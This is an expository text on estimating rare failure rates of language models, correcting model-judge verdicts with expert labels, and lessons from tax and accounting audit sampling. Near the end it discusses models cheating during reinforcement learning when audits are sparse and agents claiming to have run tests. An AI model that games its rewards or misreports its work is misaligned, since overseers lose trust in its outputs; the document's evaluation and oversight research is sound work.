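In adversarial training, people search for inputs that cause a rare failure and use them as training examples, instead of waiting for the failure to occur. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this method at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on a deliberately simple task. A language model continued a story by one sentence, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers treated any such continuation that the classifier accepted as a catastrophe.

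The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Contractors then wrote excerpts that contained an injury but still passed the classifier. A language model paraphrased some of these to produce more. In a final round, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers replaced ordinary examples with these new ones, so the amount of training data stayed the same.

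| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed among 100,033 random excerpts | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Sound excerpts rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Failures took about twice as long to find after the training, but the random test was far too small to detect any improvement. Of the two classifiers from the intermediate rounds, one missed two injuries and the other missed three. A count of two is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7, so the test couldn't rank the classifiers, although at least two people had labelled every excerpt. Random testing found about one miss per 50,000 excerpts, while a contractor with the tool could find one in under half an hour.

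Ziegler and colleagues kept misses rare by having the final classifier reject any sentence whose score for containing an injury was above 0.18%. If the scores were accurate probabilities, this threshold would suit a developer who considered missing an injury about 550 times as bad as rejecting an injury-free sentence. The strict threshold had little effect on the quality of the stories because the language model could write another sentence. It would be much more expensive if an expert had to review every rejected output.

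Search time measures how hard a failure is to find, not how often it will happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones if it looks at the wrong kinds of input. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman et al., 2026) also distinguishes exploring what rare events look like from estimating their probability.

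### Importance sampling

With importance sampling, a developer can search for failures and still estimate how often they occur. The developer samples from a distribution in which failures are more common, then gives each sample a weight to undo the change. Let p(x) be the normal probability of an input or output x, and q(x) its probability under the new distribution. Let f(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate from n samples is

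(1/n) × the sum of f(x) × p(x)/q(x).

On average, this equals the true failure rate, as long as q(x) is above zero wherever a failure is possible. Weighting by p(x)/q(x) corrects for the sampling rate, just as dividing a spot-checked reward by the audit rate does.

For example, suppose 0.1% of a medical system's answers concern drug doses for infants. One in 100 of these is dangerous, and no other answer is, so the overall failure rate is one in 100,000. If infant doses make up half of a sample of 1,000 answers, each of those 500 answers has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Experts will find about five failures among them, which gives an estimate of

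5 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. The standard error is a little under half of that. A simple random sample would need about 500,000 answers to contain five failures.

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. The other 500 answers in the sample each have a weight of about 2, so a single failure among them would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, making it about 200 times as high. If the developer samples only infant doses, the estimate will look very precise but will leave out every other kind of failure.

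Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center tested the method in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) on failure rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used three very small language models and eight types of random input. In place of a real failure, they chose a word fragment and estimated how often the model would rank it as the most likely next one. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. To find the true rates, they ran the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

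Importance sampling gave the best estimates. The alternative was to fit a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolate to events that never appeared in the sample. The better version of this method split each internal state into two parts and recombined them as if the parts were independent, which turned 65,536 observations into billions of artificial ones. Both approaches did better than ordinary random sampling.

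However, Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust the estimates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that a developer wouldn't have those probabilities. They repeated the tests without the adjustment and found that importance sampling often estimated the rarest probabilities as zero, because none of the inputs it sampled produced the target. The method based on recombined parts usually gave estimates that were too high.

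Parulekar and Liu scored the methods with a measure that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. Their own method was less biased, and it usually did best when the two kinds of error counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method benefited from its tendency to overestimate. For a catastrophic failure, a developer might reasonably prefer an estimate ten times too high to one ten times too low, but overestimates can also lead experts to look for problems that hardly exist.

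*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to complete answers. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests and used a model judge to decide whether each answer was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of requests. Among 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of requests.

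Generating answers from a modified copy of the model that complied more often, then weighting the results, matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers from the modified copy were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 that the original model would give a harmful answer, whereas 500 ordinary answers would usually include no harmful ones.

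At such low rates, the judge has to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests with only safe answers would appear to produce a harmful one within 10,000 attempts. Experts can correct this by checking the flagged answers, which are a small share of the total in ordinary sampling, but they would still miss harmful answers that the judge passed. Having experts label all 500 answers to one request would cost $100,000 at $200 per answer.

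### Reaching a rare event in steps

Parulekar and Liu also split a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose one answer in ten is longer than 1,000 words, one in ten of those is longer than 2,000, and so on for five steps. The final event has a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001.

At each step, the developer keeps the cases that got furthest, creates slight variations of them, and measures how many reach the next step. Five steps of 200 cases each would use 1,000 cases in total, and a random sample of that size would almost certainly contain no example of the final event.

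In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach on ten open models, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their internals. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated the probability of extremely long answers and, for the open models, also of very repetitive ones. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

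The steps are easy to define for length or repetition because a program can measure both exactly. Expert judgments would need a similar scale of severity, because if experts can only call an output sound or defective, there are no intermediate steps to follow. Following a scale could also lead in the wrong direction, since the most serious failure may not resemble a slightly worse version of a mild one.

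### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

A developer can also measure how likely each test query is to cause a failure, and use the riskiest queries to forecast failures at a larger scale. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one randomly generated answer to it shows a given behaviour. A query with a 1% probability will usually pass a single test, but it is much more worrying than one with a one-in-a-billion probability.

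Their method assumes that the highest probabilities follow a regular pattern. If P is the highest elicitation probability expected among n queries, then

−log(−log P) = c + d × log n,

where c and d are constants. They fit these to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend the line to a larger n. In practice, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log P by the same factor. In the following made-up example, the developer has measured the first two rows and forecasts the others.

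| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | −log P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 6.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | 5.18 |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | 3.89 |

Risk can also build up when no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ten, gave forecasts that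 were too low 72% of the time.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore useful for deciding which risks to investigate, but a low forecast is not good evidence that a model is safe.

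In a smaller test with complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. The forecasts also helped decide which of two models should generate queries in a search for failures. Using them led to the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the risks differed by more than a hundredfold, the forecasts led to the better choice 79% of the time.

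The method makes the strong assumption that future queries will resemble the test queries. People who want to misuse a model can change their approach when it fails, and Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test data, so they provide little direct evidence about billions of queries.

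Real conversations may be a better source of test inputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used a sample of real traffic to estimate how often a new model would misbehave after release. The estimates were better than those from deliberately challenging prompts in six of nine categories of disallowed content, but on average they were no better than assuming that the previous rate would continue. Eshra and colleagues add that such simulation becomes imprecise for sufficiently rare events. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains an agent so that its worst results are easier to forecast from a small set of tasks.

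### Failures that nobody finds or recognises

A search can only find failures that the searchers or their tools can trigger. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that is practically impossible to reverse. Someone could easily estimate the probability of a particular code by treating the outputs as random, but could not find an input that produces it. A model that misbehaved only on such an input would pass any feasible search.

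Searchers also differ in what they think to try. In the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, the contractors' examples tended to be borderline, especially against the later classifiers. When the researchers used the same tool, they found more direct and serious injuries, partly because they followed different strategies. Hiring several experts with different backgrounds may therefore be better than buying more hours from one.

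Finally, someone has to recognise the failure. Ziegler and colleagues assume that the overseers can safely identify a catastrophe in any new example, and they chose injuries in stories partly because people without special training can spot them. A hidden error in a structural calculation is much harder. If experts recognise only a share s of the failures they see, the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3/(s × n).

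If experts recognise only 10% of the failures they check (s = 10%), a thousand clean checks show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. If they can't recognise a type of failure at all, s is zero, and no number of clean checks gives an upper bound on how often it happens.

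## Estimating error rates from few expert labels and many model judgments

When defects are common enough for experts to find some, a developer can estimate how often they occur instead of only ruling out high rates. A model judge can help because its judgments cover every output, but the developer first has to correct for its errors.

In the running example, the judge flags 6,500 of 100,000 items. Treating every flag as an error would give an error rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true 2%. The usual 95% interval would run from about 6.35% to 6.65%, and more verdicts would narrow it without moving it closer to 2%.

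The size and direction of the error depend on the true rate. This judge's count is right only if 20% of outputs are defective, because missed defects and false alarms then cancel out. The count is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), evaluations typically report the raw share of verdicts without an interval.

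### Correcting the judge's average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the judge's average with a small set of expert labels. Let f be the judge's verdict on an output (1 for a flag, 0 for a pass) and y the expert's. The estimate is

average of f over all outputs + average of (y − f) over the labelled outputs.

In a typical random sample of 1,000 outputs, experts find 20 defects and the judge flags 65. The average gap is therefore −4.5 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 6.5% − 4.5% = 2%.

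The method, known as PPI, makes no assumption about how good the judge is, but it assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of all outputs. The gap between the judge's and the experts' labels in the sample is then, on average, the same as in the rest. As with the similar correction to training rewards, the developer must not have tuned the judge on the same labels.

For n labelled outputs and N outputs in total, the 95% interval is

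estimate ± 1.96 × √(Var(y − f)/n + Var(f)/N).

Survey statisticians have long used this formula for the mean, which they call the "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that the intervals from their method contained the true value as often as they should, while those from an earlier method for using predictions generally did not.

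As with rewards, the correction can make an estimate less precise than one from the expert labels alone. In the running example, y − f has a variance of 0.051, compared with 0.0196 for y, so the standard error is again 0.72 percentage points instead of 0.44. The developer bought 1,000 expert labels, but the effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen expert labels that would give an equally accurate estimate on their own, is only about 380.

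To see why, suppose the random sample contains 75 flagged outputs instead of the expected 65. The correction subtracts one percentage point for the ten extra flags. But only about a quarter of flagged outputs are defective, so the extra flags probably added two or three defects, and the correction should have been about a quarter as large.

### Giving the judge less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by multiplying the correction by a weight λ. The estimate becomes

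average of y over the labelled outputs + λ × (average of f over all outputs − average of f over the labelled outputs).

If λ is 1, this is essentially the original method, and if λ is 0, it ignores the judge. When unlabelled outputs are plentiful, the best weight is close to

λ = Cov(y, f)/Var(f).

For a judge that only flags or passes, this is the share of flagged outputs that are defective minus the share of passed outputs that are defective. In the running example, it is 24.6% − 0.4%, or about 0.24. The standard error falls to 0.40 points, and the effective sample size rises to about 1,220.

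With the best weight λ and enough unlabelled outputs, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times what it would be with the expert labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert's. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) point out in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that ρ² is therefore the share of expert labels that a judge saves. The judge in the running example agrees with the experts on 94.7% of outputs but saves only 18% of the labels, because most of that agreement is on sound outputs that nearly any judge would pass. A correlation of 0.7 would save about half the labels, and 0.9 about four-fifths. A judge that tends to contradict the expert can also save labels, because λ can be negative.

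In theory, the tuned method is never worse than expert labels alone once the sample is large. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) states that the untuned method is worse than expert labels alone when Var(f) exceeds twice Cov(y, f). The running example meets this condition, since Var(f) is 0.061 and twice the covariance is 0.029.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately

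The developer can do much better by using the judge before buying the labels. In stratified sampling, experts label a random sample from each of several groups, and the developer weights each group's result by its share of all outputs. In the running example, 6.5% of outputs are flagged and 93.5% are not, so the estimate is

0.065 × defect share among flagged labels + 0.935 × defect share among unflagged labels.

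If each group gets labels in proportion to its size, experts check 65 flagged outputs and 935 others. The sample can no longer contain too many flags by chance, so PPI++ has nothing left to correct. The standard error stays at 0.40 points.

But the two groups don't need the same audit rate. Among unflagged outputs, nearly every label says "sound", so each one reveals little. Flagged outputs are much more mixed. Neyman allocation, a classical rule from survey sampling, gives each group a number of labels proportional to

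size of the group × standard deviation of the expert labels within it.

The standard deviation is 0.43 for flagged outputs and 0.065 for the others. Multiplying each by its group's size gives about 2,800 and 6,100, so 315 of the 1,000 labels should go to flagged outputs. This reduces the standard error to 0.28 percentage points, which would otherwise take nearly 2,500 random labels.

| Labels on flagged outputs | Labels on other outputs | Standard error (points) | Effective sample size |
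| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 | 935 | 0.40 | 1,220 |
| 315 | 685 | 0.28 | 2,470 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.30 | 2,170 |
| 800 | 200 | 0.44 | 1,000 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.62 | 510 |

The developer doesn't know the standard deviations in advance, but the table shows that a rough guess is enough. Splitting the labels equally is almost as good as the best allocation. Putting 900 labels on flagged outputs is worse than ignoring the judge, because each defect found with the other 100 labels then stands for 935 outputs.

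Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the defects the judge misses, since they are scattered among 93,500 outputs. Under the best allocation, the standard error would be 0.24 points if the judge's false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 1%, and 0.19 points if its recall rose from 80% to 95% instead. For estimating error rates, a judge that rarely misses a defect is more useful than one that rarely raises a false alarm.

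### Labelling where the judge is unsure

A judge that gives probabilities can guide the choice of individual outputs. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, send each output to an expert with a probability π that is higher when the judge is less certain. The estimate is the average over all outputs of

f + (a/π) × (y − f),

where a is 1 if an expert labels the output and 0 otherwise. As in the correction to training rewards, dividing by the audit rate keeps the estimate right on average, even though the rate now varies between outputs. Active learning also seeks out uncertain cases, but it does so to improve a model and usually leaves out this correction. With the same π for every output, the method reduces to ordinary PPI. On data from opinion research, a census and protein studies, Zrnic and Candès report savings of over 80% of the labels that classical methods needed.

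For yes-or-no labels, they suggest making π proportional to the chance that the judge's more likely answer is wrong. In the running example, that chance is 24.6% for flagged outputs and 0.4% for the others, so about 800 labels would go to flagged outputs. The standard error would then be about 0.45 points, no better than with expert labels alone. The best π is proportional to the square root of the chance of error, because an output's contribution to the variance is roughly that chance divided by π. This would put about 345 labels on flagged outputs and bring the standard error back to 0.28 points.

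The judge's uncertainty estimates may also be wrong. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) proposes a sampling rule that protects against poor estimates, which are likely if the model was trained on little data.

### Correcting from known error rates

An older correction, named after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper, starts from the judge's recall and its false-alarm rate. If p is the share of outputs that the judge flags, the error rate is

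(p − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate).

In the running example, this is (0.065 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02. If the developer knew both rates exactly, the standard error would be only about 0.1 percentage points. But the estimate is very sensitive to errors in those rates. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 5% would raise the estimated share of defective outputs to 3.3%, and assuming 6% would lower it to 0.7%. If the developer has to measure both rates with the same 1,000 random labels, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points, more than twice that of the expert labels alone.

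Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, unless the judge is perfect, this correction is less precise than even untuned PPI with large samples. They also show that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method that uses a random sample and no other information about the outputs. Neyman allocation can be more precise than PPI++ because it changes which outputs the experts label.

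### Savings in model evaluation

Chen and colleagues tested the corrections on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. They estimated how often Claude Opus 4 beat each of three other models, using 414 to 494 votes per pair. They used a random tenth of the votes as labels and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. For some pairs, the judge's raw win rate was so inaccurate that 90% intervals based on it never contained the true value in 1,000 trials. PPI++ intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for untuned PPI and 76 to 96 for the Rogan–Gladen correction.

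But 45 human votes alone would give an interval about 25 points wide, so the model judges probably didn't reduce the number of human labels needed here. Their accuracy was often close to chance, and with so few votes, the developer can't learn much about the judges either.

Gao and colleagues compared machine translation systems using six sets of human ratings. The 95% intervals based on one language-model judge's scores alone contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time. Combining its scores with human ratings raised this to close to 95%, with narrower intervals than human ratings alone gave. The variance of the combined estimate was 11% to 167% higher on average, depending on the dataset, when people rated the two systems on different texts rather than the same ones.

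In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked which of these techniques is worth the effort. They used three sets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems, and revealed a quarter of the human labels each time. They started with a simple method, which divided the outputs into ten groups by the judge's score, labeled outputs from each group in proportion to its size, and took the weighted average. On the preference data, ignoring the scores increased the mean squared error by 7% to 62%. An evaluator would need roughly 5% to 40% more labels to make up for this, and about twice as many for one question-answering system.

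Adding a PPI-type correction after this grouping reduced the squared error by only 1% to 5%, even with the best possible weights, which a developer wouldn't know. The gains from grouping and correction also overlap in the running example. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, combine the two methods and expect the largest gains over ordinary PPI when the judge is more accurate on some kinds of output than on others.

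Allocating labels unevenly had larger effects, both good and bad. When Liu and colleagues used the judge's stated probabilities to allocate labels, the squared error fell for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, by as much as half, but rose by 72% for one of the others. For that system, the judge assigned a near-100% probability of being good to the answers in its top-scoring group, so the group received five labels instead of 25, but people approved only 77% of those answers. Making the judge's probabilities less extreme usually helped.

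A robust version of active inference beat random selection for 18 of the 19 systems but beat the simple method of proportional sampling within score groups for only four. A developer with no good evidence about where the judge fails should probably start with proportional sampling.

More accurate scores don't guarantee a better choice between models. With 250 labels per system, the uneven allocation improved most of the individual estimates but identified the best system less often than proportional allocation did (97.2% of the time versus 99.1%). Evaluators who use early results to choose which models to compare next need a different correction, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops.

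### When the corrections fail

All these methods can fail if the labelled outputs come from a different population than the outputs being assessed. Suppose the developer in the running example keeps using last month's labels while the true error rate rises to 10%. The judge now flags 12.5% of outputs. Subtracting last month's gap of 4.5 points gives 8%. Applying last month's defect shares to flagged and unflagged outputs gives only 3.5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right answer, 10%, because the judge's recall and false-alarm rate haven't changed.

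Those rates can change too, especially between models. Suppose a second model also has a 2% error rate, but its style makes the judge flag 7% of its sound outputs instead of 5%. With the first model's labels, PPI would estimate the second model's error rate at 4.0% and Rogan–Gladen at 4.6%, so the second model would appear to have at least twice the first's error rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to justify any sharing of expert labels between models, report the judge's error rates for each model, and state whether a published figure is raw or corrected and what kinds of randomness the interval covers. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can reverse their ranking.

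Very small samples can produce intervals that are too narrow. Under the best allocation in the running example, experts check 685 unflagged outputs and find three defects on average, but there is a 5% chance that they find none. If they find none, the usual formula treats the unflagged group as free of defects. With a typical result for the flagged outputs, the estimate is then 1.6% and the interval runs from about 1.3% to 1.9%, which excludes the true rate. By the rule of three, up to about 0.4% of unflagged outputs could still be defective.

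Gao and colleagues found a related problem in simulations of small samples, where the standard test too often showed differences between equally good systems. A permutation test was more reliable. It randomly reverses the signs of the measured differences to see how large an average difference could arise by chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead fits the judge's error rates within limits on how inaccurate the judge can be, which helps if the developer can set those limits correctly.

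Using early labels to decide where later ones should go can also cause bias. If the first few labels in a group happen to show no defects, the developer buys few more there, so there is little new data to correct the underestimate. If they happen to show several, the developer buys more, and the extra labels reduce the overestimate. The estimated error rate is therefore too low on average. Liu and colleagues found that adjusting the allocation partly in response to early labels made estimates more accurate for 17 of the 19 systems, but the 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

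Finally, the corrections replace the judge's opinion with the expert's, so they inherit the expert's mistakes. If experts in the running example miss 10% of defects and wrongly mark 10% of sound outputs as defective, every method that relies on their labels will estimate the error rate at about 11.6%. Even if they wrongly mark only 1% of sound outputs, the estimate will be about 2.8%. Collecting more labels from the same experts will only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

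## Audit sampling in tax enforcement, accounting and quality control

Tax authorities, accountants and manufacturers were choosing which items to check long before language models existed. Like AI developers, they have far more items than qualified inspectors, and their inspectors make mistakes. Many of their methods would work for expert labels, but some depend on facts about taxpayers, invoices or factories that aren't true of AI outputs.

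### Research audits and risk scores

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, audited 0.3% of filers for tax year 2021, according to Sahadi (2026) in *What are your chances of being audited*. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, describe the IRS's two kinds of audit. In research audits, examiners check a random sample of returns almost line by line. In operational audits, they look for specific problems in returns that seem likely to be wrong.

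The IRS uses research audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. It also uses them to fit a score that predicts which returns an audit would change significantly. Returns with high scores are more likely to get an operational audit. The IRS doesn't use the results of operational audits to fit this score or to estimate misreported individual income, which avoids the bias of learning only from returns that already looked suspicious.

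A developer could divide expert labels the same way. But random checks find fewer problems than targeted ones, so they are easy to cut when money is short. The US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the IRS's research sample fell from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000 for 2017. For tax year 2019, the IRS began testing a design that combines 1,500 returns picked at random from groups, some of which were chosen because they may reveal new kinds of error, with 2,500 returns for which a model predicts a large change in tax. Officials expect the smaller sample to make the tax gap estimate less certain.

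An organisation may also have to prove that its random checks are random. The Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA) carried out a review, *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022), after a news report questioned how tax returns were selected. According to a summary by the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, *TIGTA Finds IRS Audit Selection Process Flawed But Not Politically Motivated* (2022), the inspector general concluded that the original samples were random. An AI developer can make its sampling easy to check by saving the list of outputs and the random seed before each draw.

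### Finding unpaid tax and estimating it with the same audits

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They treated a sample of research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers. Each year, a method chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns and received the results a year later.

The greedy method audits the returns with the highest predicted underpayment and uses the same prediction model to estimate the average underpayment across all returns. The paper's method, adaptive bin sampling, groups returns by predicted underpayment and picks at random within each group, drawing more often from the high groups. Every return therefore has a known chance of selection, and dividing each audited return's underpayment by that chance removes the bias from the estimated average, as with spot-checked rewards.

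| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Greedy, with 10% random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Adaptive bins, most revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |
| Adaptive bins, steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

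Each targeted method found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random audits, and the differences among the targeted methods were within the margin of error. Henderson and colleagues prefer adaptive bins because public agencies often need a provably unbiased estimate.

An AI developer may have other priorities. Combining bias and random variation gives a typical error of about 31% for the first version of adaptive bins, 19% for the greedy method and 10% for the greedy method with some random audits, compared with 15% for the fully random sample. The bias of the greedy method with random audits is a disadvantage if the developer wants to track quality over many months, because bias doesn't average out as random errors do. But the developer could use the labels from the random audits to correct the model's estimate, as prediction-powered inference does.

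These results may not carry over fully to AI training. Henderson and colleagues warn that greedy selection may explore too little in a larger population. A year's delay also matters less for tax returns than for a policy that can change completely in a few days of training.

### When an unanswered letter counts as a finding

Scores can also direct audits towards the wrong people. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it doesn't know anyone's race when it selects returns. According to SIEPR's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*, a Stanford summary of the research, most of the disparity came from audits by mail. The researchers traced the disparity to an automated system that flags possible problems in returns.

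GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) describes a feedback loop that may contribute to the racial disparity in audits. The IRS uses past results to plan future audits, and it tries to avoid audits that change nothing. But if a taxpayer doesn't answer its letters, it closes the case as a change. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, so the IRS could keep choosing the kinds of return whose filers don't respond, whether or not they owe anything. Some of the system's risk scores also dated from 2001. Differences in compliance could explain part of the disparity too, for example if some groups more often claim credits with complicated rules.

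The same thing could happen with expert labels. Suppose reviewers mark an output as defective whenever they run out of time, and the developer trains a model judge on their labels. The judge will learn to flag long and unfamiliar outputs, reviewers will see more of them and run out of time more often, and the new labels will seem to confirm its judgments. Reviewers should therefore have a separate label for cases they couldn't resolve.

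Better selection of returns doesn't make up for a lack of auditors. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audit revenue fell by 35% in fiscal 2025 as the IRS lost thousands of enforcement workers, though some of the money may arrive as more cases close. In FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says*, an official says the agency might shelve a model that flags returns because nobody may be left to audit them. Fewer audits also provide less data for training such models.

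### What examiners miss

The IRS estimates that its research examiners miss nearly half of the tax that individuals underreport. For 2014 to 2016, the examiners' findings implied that individuals underreported $145 billion of tax a year, which the IRS raised to $278 billion. It makes this adjustment by comparing examiners who have each audited at least 15 returns with the same kind of income and estimating what a hypothetical best examiner would have found.

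This adjustment can't correct for errors that every examiner misses. In one pilot, the IRS gave returns with incomes above $30 million to its usual research examiners and to specialists in wealthy taxpayers. The specialists generally identified different problems. GAO notes that if the usual examiners never detect those problems, the adjustment leaves them out too. The adjustment could also be too high if some examiners report errors that aren't there.

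AI developers can measure missed errors more directly. IRS officials say they can't audit the same taxpayer twice, but a developer can give the same output to two experts. Suppose the first finds 40 defects, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second expert found half of the first one's defects, so the 30 are probably about half of the total, which would be 60. Together they found 50, so about ten remain unfound. The estimate works only if the experts' mistakes are independent, and it leaves out defects that neither could recognise.

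### Fines and the fear of an audit

Audits can also discourage people from cheating in the first place. The standard economic model comes from Allingham and Sandmo (1972), in *Income tax evasion*. *An Evasive Topic*, a review of later theory, describes it as a choice under uncertainty by a taxpayer who dislikes risk. In a simple version, a taxpayer gains g by hiding income. An audit, which has probability p, takes back the gain and adds a fine F. The average profit from cheating is

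(1 − p) × g − p × F,

so cheating doesn't pay on average if

F ≥ g × (1 − p)/p.

To make cheating unprofitable on average, the fine must be at least 99 times the gain at an audit rate of 1%, and about 332 times at 0.3%. If the fine is smaller, someone who dislikes risk will still cheat a little, though less than someone who is indifferent to risk.

Most people pay most of their tax even though real fines are nowhere near this high. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), which reports a Danish field experiment, helps explain why. The researchers took a representative sample of over 40,000 filers and had a randomly chosen half thoroughly audited. The next year, some filers in both halves received letters threatening an audit.

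Kleven and colleagues report in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* that the audits found people evading tax on 0.3% of income that a third party, such as an employer, had reported to the authorities, and on 37% of income that only they reported. Since third parties reported 95% of all income, these rates imply an overall evasion rate of about 2%. The letters also made people report more of the income that nobody else reported, and the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit. In the US, people similarly misreport about 1% of income when there is substantial third-party reporting and 55% when there is little or none.

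The deterrence model doesn't fit AI training well. A taxpayer can read about a fine and decide not to risk it, but reinforcement learning changes a model only through the rewards and penalties it applies. Suppose a training step uses 500 outputs, 25 of them cheats, and the audit rate is 1%. The chance of catching at least one cheat is 22%, so in most steps the model gets the full reward for cheating and no fine. A fine 99 times the gain would offset that reward on average, but the updates that applied it would be rare and very large. Large fines caused trouble in experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues.

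Training has one big advantage over tax enforcement because all the outputs come from one policy, so penalising one cheat makes similar cheats less likely everywhere. This may be why Moya and colleagues lost so little by auditing only a quarter of accepted answers.

The Danish letters are no evidence that a language model would react to a warning of a possible audit as people do. The results on third-party reporting are probably more useful. If an agent says it ran the tests on its code, a log that it can't edit will show whether it did. Such records make some errors easy to detect in every output, so experts can spend their time on claims that no record can confirm.

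### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

Accountants who audit a company's books often use monetary-unit sampling, in which they select individual dollars at random and check the invoice or account that each dollar belongs to. A $50,000 invoice is therefore 50 times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one.

The size of the sample depends on the tolerable misstatement, the largest error the auditor can accept in a balance. Suppose the balance is $10 million, the tolerable misstatement is $300,000, and the auditor expects no errors. The auditor needs to rule out an error rate of 3% of dollars. By the rule of three, ruling this out with 95% confidence takes

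3 / 0.03 = 100 sampled dollars.

The auditor can start at a random point and take every 100,000th dollar, which guarantees that any invoice of $100,000 or more gets checked.

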